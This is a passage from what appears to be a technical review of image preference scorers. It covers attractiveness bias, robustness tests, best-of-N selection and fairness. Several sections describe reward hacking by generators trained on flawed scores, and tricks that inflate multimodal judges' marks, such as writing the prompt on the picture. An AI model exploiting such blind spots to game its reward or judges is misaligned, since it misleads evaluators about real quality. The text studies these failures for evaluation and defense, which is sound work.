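To detect a shared bias, researchers need information about image quality that does not come from votes. Mannering and colleagues got it by using real photographs. They recruited 51 people through the survey platform Prolific and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. Half the faces were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the rest were made by a diffusion model trained on that collection, but participants believed that all of them were AI-generated. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, participants rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

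The main test used only the two real photographs in each set. Neither has generation faults, so a ranking by fidelity should not depend on who is better-looking. Mannering and colleagues subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one and averaged the differences for each participant. Under both instructions, the higher-ranked photograph was rated more attractive on average (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and p = 0.0006 for aesthetic preference). Faces that participants found trustworthy also ranked higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity made no significant difference.

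So the link is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 47 participants. Its size is less certain, since a p-value does not measure that. The test also accounts for variation among participants but not among the 200 real faces, so another set of photographs might give a stronger or weaker link.

Two other explanations remain. Participants rated attractiveness after they had ranked the same faces, and ranking a face highly may have led them to rate it as more attractive. The photographs may also differ in quality. None of them carried the dataset's "blurry" label, but attractive celebrities may more often have had good photographers and flattering light.

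Other studies each avoid one of these problems. In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) had 2,748 people rate photographs of 462 individuals. Each photograph had a version with a beauty filter and one without, and nobody saw both versions of the same person. The filtered versions got higher ratings for attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness. This is the attractiveness halo effect, the tendency to credit good-looking people with unrelated virtues. The photographer and lighting were the same in both versions, but the questions were about the person, not the picture.

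In *Too beautiful to be fake*, Makowski, Te and colleagues had participants rate the attractiveness of 109 faces, then told them that about half were AI-generated, when all were real. The 145 participants in the final sample judged 44% of the faces to be fake. Men were more likely to judge attractive faces real, while women were more likely to judge both very attractive and very unattractive faces real. Attractiveness explained only about 2% of the variation in these judgements. If it has a similarly small effect on ratings of image quality, it will rarely lead raters to prefer a bad picture to a good one, but it may determine which of two good pictures they prefer.

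### A simulated leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate an Elo leaderboard like Arena's, with real photographs and generated faces as the two competitors. One version used the less attractive real face and the more attractive generated face from each set. The other used the more attractive real face and the less attractive generated one. They ran each version 10,000 times, with the comparisons in random order.

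| Faces compared | Fidelity instruction | Aesthetic instruction | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated faces more attractive by 33.8 points | Generated lead by 117 | Generated lead by 131 | Generated lead by 124 |
| Real faces more attractive by 9.8 points | Generated lead by 3 | Real lead by 24 | Real lead by 12 |

A lead of 124 Elo points means winning about 67% of the votes, and a lead of 12 points means winning just under 52%.

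The two versions are not symmetric, because their attractiveness gaps differ so much. Each set had two real and two generated faces, so the averages for the selected faces also give the overall averages, which are 48.8 for real faces and 60.8 for generated ones. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* also reports that people found generated faces more attractive than real ones, though it cites an earlier study that found the opposite. Because the generated faces average so much higher overall, the gap is small in the version where the real faces are more attractive.

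A straight line through the two overall results gives a rough correction for attractiveness. The line rises by about 3.1 Elo points for each point of attractiveness, and at equal attractiveness the generated faces would lead by about 19 Elo points. Attractiveness would then explain about 105 points of their 124-point lead. Two results can't show that the relation is linear, but Mannering and colleagues also repeated the simulation at other attractiveness gaps and found an uneven upward trend.

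The estimate also weakens the study's claim that attractiveness can outweigh fidelity. If real photographs do no better than equally attractive generated faces, participants probably saw little difference in fidelity. An automatic detector did rate the generated faces as more likely to be fake in 87 of the 100 sets, but it may have used traces that people don't notice. The simulation better supports the claim that attractiveness decides between images of similar visible quality, which the best generators usually produce.

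Mannering and colleagues report standard errors of 0.6 Elo points, but these reflect only the random order of the comparisons, and using a different group of 47 people could change the result by much more. They also describe the simulation as a constructed scenario that shows a vulnerability, not a measurement of any existing leaderboard. On a real leaderboard, both generators get the same prompt, and many prompts involve no face. If one generator's faces were 5 points more attractive than another's, the straight line implies a gain of about 16 Elo points on prompts that involve faces.

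### Which facial attributes raise the score

Scorers trained on such choices should have the same bias. Mannering and colleagues tested this with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that can redraw a face with one attribute changed. They edited 100 CelebA-HQ photographs along each of the dataset's 40 labelled attributes, four times per attribute at random strengths, which gave 16,000 images. They scored every image against the caption "a photo of a face" and correlated the score with the strength of the edit. They used the scorers already described and MPS, a preference model designed to learn several dimensions of preference.

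| Scorer | Strongest correlate | Second strongest |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive (0.68) | Chubby (−0.58) |
| PickScore | Attractive (0.64) | Young (0.56) |
| HPSv3 | Attractive (0.52) | Oval face (0.47) |
| MPS | Attractive (0.49) | Pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | Wearing a necklace (−0.34) |
| LAION-Aesthetics | Blond hair (0.37) | Pointy nose (0.35) |
| CLIP | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | Bushy eyebrows (0.33) |

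"Attractive" ranks first for four of the five preference models and fourth for ImageReward, at 0.30. It is not among the top five for CLIP, the model that PickScore and HPSv2.1 are built on, so those two models probably learned the pattern from people's choices.

The ranking of the attributes means less than it seems to, because "attractive" is a summary judgement. An edit in that direction probably makes a face younger, slimmer and more oval at once, while the other edits each target one trait. A single trait is unlikely to have a stronger effect than several combined. The edit may also improve the picture itself, for example by smoothing out rendering blemishes, which Mannering and colleagues accept they cannot rule out.

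They therefore repeated the test on unedited photographs, relying mainly on HPSv3 because its training data, unlike that of most other scorers, included real photographs. HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness labels at r = 0.35 on both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a set of faces with beauty ratings from 1 to 5. Attractiveness therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in the scores. In a regression that removes the weakest predictors first, "attractive" was the last CelebA-HQ attribute removed, though an attribute that summarizes many traits has an advantage in this test too.

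With captions that a language model had written for each edited image, the correlation with attractiveness was generally weaker. It disappeared for ImageReward but remained for every other preference model. Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward's instructions kept raters' attention on the picture by emphasizing fidelity and asking for separate ratings before the ranking. But ImageReward also has a different architecture and was trained on different images, so the instructions are only one possible reason.

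The attractiveness labels are opinions. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), two people independently labelled 1,000 CelebA images and disagreed about "attractive" on 377 of them, but about "sideburns" on only 105. Random disagreement usually weakens a correlation, so the true correlation between attractiveness and the scores may be stronger than 0.35. Raters' shared tastes can also affect the labels. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues found that people rated younger faces and women's faces as more attractive, so part of the apparent effect of attractiveness may be an effect of age or gender.

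### When the prompt asks for an unattractive face

Correlations cannot show whether raising a score makes faces more attractive. To test this, Mannering and colleagues gave generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used a procedure called ReNO to adjust the starting noise so that the HPSv2.1 score rose. They measured attractiveness from 0 to 1 with a network trained on labelled photographs. After 20 steps on 5,000 images, the average attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87, while their average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. SDXL-Turbo, which followed the prompt less well to begin with, went from 0.49 to 0.69 in attractiveness.

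HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input, so its score should fall when a face the prompt describes as "unattractive" becomes attractive. Other gains in the score outweigh any such drop. Some of those gains could come from better rendering, which may also raise measured attractiveness, because the network that measures it was trained on real photographs and may give lower scores to faces with rendering faults. But measured attractiveness rises from 0.15 to 0.87, which is probably too much for rendering alone to explain, and the faces in the example images are plainly better-looking. Running the same procedure with a scorer that lacks the bias would show how much of the rise comes from rendering.

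In a smaller test with PixArt-α, attractiveness rose whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive one or just a face. A classifier also judged that 61 of these 300 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, and most of the faces that changed age group became younger.

Training had a similar effect. When Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a face generator on PickScore, predicted attractiveness tended to rise over three rounds of training in both cases. Of the 18 open-weight generators on the Arena leaderboard in August 2026, 10 had documented training on human preferences, 3 had none, and the documentation for the other 5 was unclear. Votes that favour attractive faces may therefore help shape generators that are later ranked by such votes.

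### Whether the preference is an error

Whether a scorer should rate attractive faces higher depends on what the score is for. People do like attractive faces, so one could argue that the higher ratings are right, but Ferrara and colleagues proved that the votes cannot settle this.

The objection is correct if the purpose is to predict popularity, because removing the preference would make the prediction worse. But the raters still have to resemble the audience. In *Let's put a smile on that face*, Valuch, Pelowski and colleagues (2023) found that women rated pictures of men as less beautiful than pictures of women, while men showed no such difference in their ratings.

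Raters told to rank images by fidelity still ranked photographs of attractive people higher. If the purpose is to measure fidelity, this preference is an error, because a subject's attractiveness is no evidence of how faithfully an image shows a face. A finding that one generator draws more realistic people should not depend on how attractive those people are.

The objection is weakest when the score is meant to check whether an image follows its prompt. When a user asks for an unattractive face, general taste is a poor guide, as it is when the user asks for a grim picture. If the prompt doesn't mention looks, an attractive face and a plain one fit it equally well. Mannering and colleagues similarly propose that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it.

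Judging the beauty of a portrait is harder to classify. Schulz and Hayn-Leichsenring (2017), in *Face Attractiveness versus Artistic Beauty in Art Portraits*, had separate groups of 20 students rate the same paintings for either the sitter's attractiveness or the painting's beauty. The two ratings can be close. Thomas Gainsborough's portrait of the Reverend Samuel Kilderbee averaged 0.24 for attractiveness and 0.31 for beauty, on scales from 0 to 1. But when students saw the paintings for three seconds instead of a twentieth of a second, attractiveness ratings fell slightly and beauty ratings tended to rise.

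When Valuch and colleagues digitally added a faint smile to portraits, people rated the person as more attractive and the picture as more beautiful. A photographer who waits for the right expression has arguably taken a better picture, so some of what makes a sitter appealing may be part of the portrait's quality, though the case for including bone structure is much weaker.

### Changing the instructions

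In the study by Mannering and colleagues, the link between attractiveness and ranking was weaker among participants who ranked by fidelity than among those who ranked by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). The test was one-sided, so it could detect a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Between the two versions of the simulated leaderboard, the relative rating of the real faces moved by 155 points under the aesthetic instruction and by 115 under the fidelity instruction. As a rough estimate, asking for fidelity therefore reduced the shift by a quarter.

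More explicit instructions may not remove the rest of this bias. Valuch and colleagues told 112 people to judge the beauty of the picture and not the attractiveness of the person, but the two ratings still correlated, at 0.37 and 0.41 in the two experiments. They expect a weaker correlation for more varied pictures, because their portraits were all framed similarly, which left few other differences to judge. Some people separated the two judgements better than others, and those who said they could do it well generally did. Researchers could therefore select raters with a short test that shows attractive people in bad photographs and plain people in good ones.

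Giving raters more time might also reduce their bias. In the survey by Mannering and colleagues, participants who took longer tended to show less bias, though the trend was not statistically significant.

### Correcting the score

Bias in votes that researchers have already collected can be reduced during training. Ferrara and colleagues add a term for the raters' bias towards a named attribute, so that training does not treat the whole preference as quality. They tested this on language models trained directly on votes. In data with an artificial bias towards certain names in the signature, ordinary training raised the probability of the favoured attribute from an even split to 0.96, and their method removed 81 to 95% of that shift. With real raters who favoured longer answers, it removed about half of the resulting increase in length. The same term could be used to train an image scorer,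 but someone would first have to label the attractiveness of every face in the data.

Mannering and colleagues correct the score after training. If S is the original score and A the predicted attractiveness of the face, the adjusted score is:

Ŝ = S + β₀ × A + β₁

They chose the two β values to keep Ŝ close to S while reducing the mutual information between Ŝ and A, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. In practice, β₀ is negative, so it deducts from the score for attractiveness. They fitted the values on 1,000 images from each generator and tested them on another 9,000. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation with predicted attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four scorers and five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

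This correction helps when comparing images from the same generator, but it leaves a leaderboard of average scores almost unchanged. Adding a constant does not change mutual information, so the best β₁ is the value that keeps Ŝ closest to S, which is −β₀ times the average of A. The average adjusted score then equals the average original score. Mannering and colleagues fitted the correction separately for each generator, so a generator that draws unusually attractive people keeps the whole advantage in its average.

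Fitting one pair of values to the pooled images from all the generators would fix this. If β₀ were −2 and two generators had average attractiveness of 0.8 and 0.6, the first would lose 0.4 points relative to the second.

The correction also depends on its attractiveness predictor, which matches CelebA's labels 81% of the time. The predictor learned the tastes of the people who labelled its training photographs, and if it rates young women highest, the correction will lower their scores the most. The correction may also penalize real quality, because a clean rendering can make a face look more attractive. Anyone who uses it needs to check how it affects different groups, and to switch it off when the prompt asks for an attractive face.

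Replacing the preference model with a multimodal judge may not avoid the problem. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues asked seven small open models 91 questions about people in photographs, such as whether someone was confident or insecure. On average, a beauty filter significantly changed the pattern of answers for 86.2% of the questions. These questions were about the people, not image quality, and current judges are much stronger models, so the bias in their verdicts on images remains to be measured. Showing these judges pairs of real photographs, as Mannering and colleagues did with people, would test it directly.

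## Robustness: visible defects, irrelevant changes and optimisation

Attractiveness is one of many properties that can change a score even when the quality it should reflect has not changed. A robust scorer must meet three requirements, and each needs its own test. Defect sensitivity means the score falls when a picture has a visible fault, such as a hand with six fingers. Invariance means the score stays the same when only something irrelevant changes, such as a slight increase in brightness when the score is meant to measure prompt match. Robustness to optimisation means a high score still indicates high quality after someone has selected pictures, or trained a generator, to raise the score.

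A scorer can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. One that gives every picture a 5 is perfectly invariant to irrelevant changes but detects no faults. A sharpness meter penalises blur, but it also scores a picture higher when its contrast is increased. A scorer that does well on both counts with ordinary pictures may still give top marks to a strange pattern that ordinary pictures never contain, and training a generator on the score tends to make the generator produce such patterns. A scorer with large random errors may miss many faults and still be safe for choosing the best of a hundred pictures, if very large errors are rare enough.

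### Visible faults

To test defect sensitivity, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of generated pictures, each with one clean and one visibly malformed picture for the same prompt, and checked which picture each scorer rated higher. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Malformed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
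| LAION-Aesthetics | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM (fine-tuned prompt-match model) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, the standard error is about 0.035, so the result for HPS is indistinguishable from chance. Two models built to judge technical image quality, DeQA and MANIQA, did no better, at 0.51 and 0.39. MANIQA and the aesthetics predictor preferred the malformed picture more often than chance would explain. However, each pair consists of two separate pictures rather than two versions of one, so differences in colour or composition may have affected the scores.

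Ties are a different weakness. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, presumably because a malformed toaster is still recognisable as a toaster. In the other 59 pairs, it scored the clean picture higher 46 times. UnifiedReward gave different scores in 110 pairs and scored the clean picture higher in 86 of them. In a comparison between generators, scorers like these would hide one generator's malformed pictures, while the aesthetics predictor might give those pictures higher scores.

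The 0.80 for ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' remedy, deserves more caution than the other figures. The test set is small, the same team made both the scorer and the test, and they do not say whether the roughly 200 images they used to tune the scorer are separate from the test pairs.

A well-formed picture can also show the wrong thing. *CROC* (Leiter, Asano and colleagues, 2025) tests whether scorers notice this, using prompts that differ in one detail, such as "a red ring finger" and "a red thumb". The team generated 56,000 pictures for eight difficult categories, and one person removed more than half because they did not fit their prompts. A scorer passes if it rates a fitting picture above one made for the contrasting prompt, and if it rates the right prompt above the wrong one for a given picture. Every open-source scorer failed at least 24% of the cases about body parts. When choosing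 between pictures, CLIPScore, PickScore and three others averaged at most 70% correct, against at least 85% for VQAScore. The best scorer overall was VQAScore with GPT-4o as the underlying model. The pictures kept after the manual check could still contain distortions, so a high result indicates that a scorer can match pictures to prompts, but not that it can detect malformed hands.

### Changes that should not matter

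For *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues asked multimodal judges to mark how well 500 DALL·E 3 pictures matched their prompts. They then altered the pictures in ways that could not improve the match and asked for new marks. People gave the original pictures an average of 2.57 on a scale up to 5. The judges' average marks for the 100 indoor scenes, where the alterations had some of their largest effects, were as follows:

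| Judge | Original | Brighter | Black borders | Prompt written on picture | Boxes around objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 2.01 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.53 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.64 | 2.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.95 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 3.17 | 2.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 2.30 | 1.42 |

Writing the prompt on the picture raised every judge's average score for every type of scene. GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes rose by 44%, and LLaVA's more than doubled. GPT-4.1's averages rose by between 4 and 7% across the five types. Most people would probably think less of a picture with the prompt written across it, so a higher score is an error.

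The evidence for the subtler changes is weaker. Hwang and colleagues count an alteration as successful whenever it raises the average mark, and by this standard alterations succeeded against GPT-4o in 23 of 34 combinations of scene type and alteration. If the alterations had only added random noise to the marks, the average would still have risen in about 17 of the 34. A beauty filter on pictures of people raised the marks for prompt match from four judges and lowered them from the other four, which does not suggest that judges generally favour filtered faces when marking prompt match.

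Small shifts matter more when two generators are close. Hwang and colleagues made a second set of pictures with the same settings and had GPT-4.1-mini compare the two sets. In four of the five scene types, the first set won no more often than the second. After they altered only the first set, it won more often than the second in all four. Telling the judge to ignore superficial changes hardly helped. Black borders still raised its scores by 10.1%, compared with 10.4% without the instruction. Newer judges may be less affected by these alterations, though among the models tested, larger ones were not consistently more robust.

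Researchers have put text reward models through a wider range of changes. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a standard set of prompts with a better and a worse answer. They added typos, paraphrased the text, or wrapped it in ten quotation marks on each side, all of which should leave the better answer better. A reward model they had trained in the standard way lost accuracy in every category:

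| Category | Original accuracy | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% |

Leading public reward models showed similar drops. The one with the highest original accuracy no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 transformations. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, while the incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, so its high score had depended partly on the format.

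They also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On difficult chat, this cut the accuracy lost to changes in the text from 16.6 to 8.7 points. Accuracy on the original examples fell by about 4 points, while accuracy on the changed ones rose from 54.1 to 57.7%. The training also helped with kinds of changes it had not included. An image scorer could in principle be trained the same way, on pairs of pictures that differ slightly.

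Most of the changes in *reWordBench* apply to both answers, so a scorer passes if both scores move by the same amount. When comparing image generators, however, if one tends to produce brighter pictures, a scorer's response to brightness affects only that generator's average. Altering only one side of a comparison, as Hwang and colleagues did, is therefore the better test for a benchmark. They did not test resizing or compression, which can both differ between generators, or preference models such as PickScore or HPSv3.

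A deliberate search can find harmful changes that are almost invisible. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) reports an attack that changed pixel values by at most 2 on a scale of 255 to move the CLIP score in the desired direction. After the attack, images of noise outscored the output of a strong image editor. Such a pattern is very unlikely to appear by accident, but optimising a score also searches for whatever raises it. A metric that resists accidental changes may therefore still fail under optimisation.

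### How much of a selected score is real

Even honest selection inflates a score. How much it does so follows from the earlier model of a score as quality plus error, s = q + e, with both parts independent and normally distributed and an average error of zero. Since e is independent of q, the covariance of q and s is just Var(q), and the variance of s is Var(q) + Var(e). For normal variables, expected quality is a straight line in the score, with a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of s:

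E[q | s] = m + [Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e))] × (s − m)

where m is the average quality, and so also the average score. Equal variances give a slope of one half, which is why only half of the gain was real in the earlier example. If the error has three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the gain is real.

Suppose that quality q and scoring error e each have a standard deviation of 1, so that the score s has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The picture with the best score out of 100 therefore scores about 3.55 above average, but its quality is only 1.77 above average. Selection by a perfect judge would raise quality by 2.51, so the noisy scorer still achieves 71% of the possible improvement. But if a developer reports the winning scores and a rival with an equally good generator submits its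 first picture, the developer's lead appears to be twice the real difference in quality.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) compares pictures that different scorers selected, using a search budget 96 times the cost of making one ordinary picture:

| Scorer used to select | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Language-model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
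| Aesthetics predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Each individual scorer gives its highest average score to the pictures it selected. This is partly legitimate, because the scorers measure different things, and selecting for beauty should yield more beautiful pictures. The grader, which was not used for selection, rated the ensemble's pictures highest, but its four averages are within about 2 points of one another.

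### When the largest errors win

Under the normal model, selection exaggerates an improvement but never reverses it. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens with other kinds of error when quality has an upper limit. A score far above average can come from a good picture with a moderate error or an ordinary picture with an enormous one. If errors are normal, enormous ones are so improbable that a good picture is the likelier explanation, and the quality of the selected picture keeps rising with the number of candidates, N. If errors are heavy-tailed, as in Student's t-distribution, an enormous error is the likelier explanation. An extreme score then carries almost no information about quality, and with enough candidates the selected picture is on average no better than a random one. With Laplace errors, an intermediate case, the gains level off.

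The size of the error may also depend on the quality. If a scorer is more erratic on bad pictures, the highest scores can come mostly from bad ones, and selection can do worse than a random choice even with normal errors. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) has a formula for problems with right and wrong answers. Let right answers have the higher mean score (μ_c above μ_w) and wrong answers the wider spread (σ_w above σ_c). Selection helps at first, and the wrong answers catch up at roughly

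n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

candidates. If the means differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the spreads differ by only 0.3, it is about 260. The same reasoning applies to clean and malformed pictures, so best-of-100 selection could be safe with one scorer and harmful with another that has only a slightly wider spread on malformed pictures.

Pair accuracy can miss this difference because it covers the whole range of scores, while at N = 64 about half of the selected outputs come from the top 1%. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, selection failed even though the scorer ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

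Failures of this kind were uncommon in real text data. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, none involving pictures, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all of them involving writing code, the top eighth of the scores contained answers that were worse than average. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs with the reward model Starling-7B lowered the share of correct ones by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as their measure of the top scores at predicting where limiting the number of answers to choose from would help, so it remains a useful warning sign.

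### When training seeks out the errors

Best-of-N selection only chooses among pictures the generator already makes, whereas training changes which pictures it makes, so an error that was once too rare to matter can become common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) supports this distinction. It finds that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, best-of-N avoids the severe failures that can occur in training, even when training includes a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original's.

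In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed reward model in place of people and optimised language models against other reward models trained to imitate it. The fixed model's reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and later fell, while the imitations' scores kept rising. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million therefore raises the limit by only about 22%, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind is a slow way to make hard optimisation safe.

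Optimising against an imperfect reward model does not always lower quality. The harm depends on whether the model's errors favour outputs that optimisation can easily produce. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every output does no harm, like the free constant in preference models.

Training an image generator on one reward often fails to improve other quality scores and can lower them. Hong and colleagues trained the open generator Janus-Pro by reinforcement learning on four rewards: HPS, an object detector, the prompt-match model ORM, and HPS combined with the detector. Training on each reward raised that reward's score. Training on HPS also raised the aesthetic score but lowered both measures of prompt match, and the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or on ORM lowered HPS, the aesthetic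 score and DeQA. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. The combined reward gave steadier, moderate gains.

The pictures changed in ways that fit the rewards. HPS led to garish, oversaturated colours, while the detector and ORM led to plain scenes built around the requested objects. Under all four rewards, the pictures contained malformed objects, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. This agrees with the test on pairs, in which none of these scorers reliably penalised such faults.

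It is less clear whether overall quality fell. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the generators on the WISE benchmark. After training on HPS, the realism score of the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro rose from 0.36 to 0.45, while that of the seven-billion-parameter version fell from 0.55 to 0.47. The larger model's result is reward hacking in the strict sense, because its reward rose as its quality fell. The smaller model seems to have had enough room for improvement that even a flawed reward helped.

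Training on other rewards produces other defects. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows images from late in training that drift towards animation or include people their prompts did not mention. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training on GenEval alone often produces simplified scenes with missing backgrounds. Ma and colleagues saw more natural colours and fewer distortions when they trained on HPSv3 than on PickScore, ImageReward or HPSv2, but they developed HPSv3 themselves.

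In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on CLIP alone and tracked its scores on three other scorers. ICT measures how fully the picture represents the text, and HP scores the picture without using the text.

| Change from the original | After 200 steps | After 300 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
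| ICT | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

A developer who checked only at step 200 would have seen a gain with almost no loss. A developer who used ICT as the independent check would have seen the gain confirmed throughout, because ICT also measures agreement between picture and text.

Averages can hide damage to individual pictures, so Ba and colleagues also count the share of pictures that improve on every scorer. With their own training method, 48% improved on both of two scorers and 17% on all four. If each of the four scores were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, about 6% of pictures would improve on all four, so 17% is better than chance but still modest.

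### Where reward hacking comes from

Some researchers have recently blamed the training procedure. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) argues that the root cause is that most methods score only the finished picture and apply the same reward to every denoising step, although the steps have different roles. Ba and colleagues blame a shared target score. They argue that some prompts allow much higher scores than others, so pushing all of them towards one level forces shortcuts on prompts where the highest score achievable without shortcuts is low. However, the loss they criticise is a constant C minus the weighted rewards, and C disappears from the gradient, so changing it would not affect training. Their argument is stronger as a point about when to stop, since training continues to push for higher scores on prompts whose pictures can no longer genuinely improve.

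Ba and colleagues' second explanation is that weak scorers are easier to exploit. In their tests, CLIP predicted people's choices 60.3% of the time and HPS 72.9%, against 87.6% for ICT and 88.5% for HP. The ranking is plausible, but Ba also led the earlier work that introduced ICT and one of the two datasets in the test, so the comparison may favour ICT.

Blind spots in the scorer can explain why a shortcut scores well, while the optimisation procedure cannot, though it probably affects how quickly a generator finds the shortcut. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives an example from 3D generation, where an object may end up with several front faces because the scorer works on flat images. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* provides more direct evidence, since a KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but the penalised and unpenalised runs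 produced pictures with similar faults once they reached similar rewards.

### What ensembles and ArtifactReward repair

If blind spots are the main cause, adding a scorer that detects the fault should help more than slowing the training. Hong and colleagues built such a scorer, ArtifactReward, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B without changing its weights. They started with a simple question about unrealistic artifacts, collected the pictures the model got wrong, had the question rewritten based on those mistakes, and kept the versions that worked best. The final wording tells the model to look for faults such as blending errors and misplaced objects and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The score is the probability that the model answers "no".

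GPT-4o's ratings on WISE show the effect on the larger Janus-Pro:

| Reward used in training | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| All three | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Adding the detector to HPS reversed the losses in consistency and realism, so an ensemble can correct much of the damage. Hong and colleagues still found oversaturated colours and malformed objects in the resulting images, and neither scorer reliably penalises these defects. ArtifactReward raised realism much further but removed most of the aesthetic gain from HPS, which may not matter if that gain came from exaggerated colour. On EvalAlign, a separate benchmark that uses a fine-tuned model as its judge, adding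 ArtifactReward to HPS raised faithfulness from 0.85 to 1.07.

Models made all of these judgements, and Hong and colleagues report no blind comparison by people. ArtifactReward itself preferred the malformed picture in 39 of the 202 test pairs, and longer training against it would tend to make the faults it misses more common.

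## Fairness of the scores given to images of different people

A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" does not mention race, gender or age, but the person in the picture will appear to have all three. For most purposes these attributes are irrelevant, like brightness or a black border. But a scorer that favours one group can do more damage than one that favours brightness, because developers also use its scores to filter training data and select pictures.

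### Four meanings of a fair score

Counterfactual equality concerns counterfactual image sets, whose pictures match except in one attribute. If picture a shows a male doctor in a ward and picture b shows the same scene with a female doctor, both should get the same score for any prompt p that leaves gender open:

R(a, p) = R(b, p)

Invariance does not need matched pictures. It requires pictures of equal quality, as careful human judges see it, to get equal scores on average, whichever group the subject belongs to:

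E[R | quality = q, group = g] = E[R | quality = q, group = h], for every q

The comparison has to use the same prompts for both groups, so that the free constant cancels.

This idea comes from psychometrics, the science of testing. Suppose a reading test includes a question about sailing, and pupils from inland towns get it right less often. The question may still be fair, because those pupils may be weaker readers. Test designers therefore compare pupils with the same reading ability. If the inland pupils still do worse, the question also measures knowledge of sailing. Psychometricians call this item bias or differential item functioning. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines group fairness for text reward models similarly. When the texts are equally good, the average scores of any two groups may differ by at most a small amount ε.

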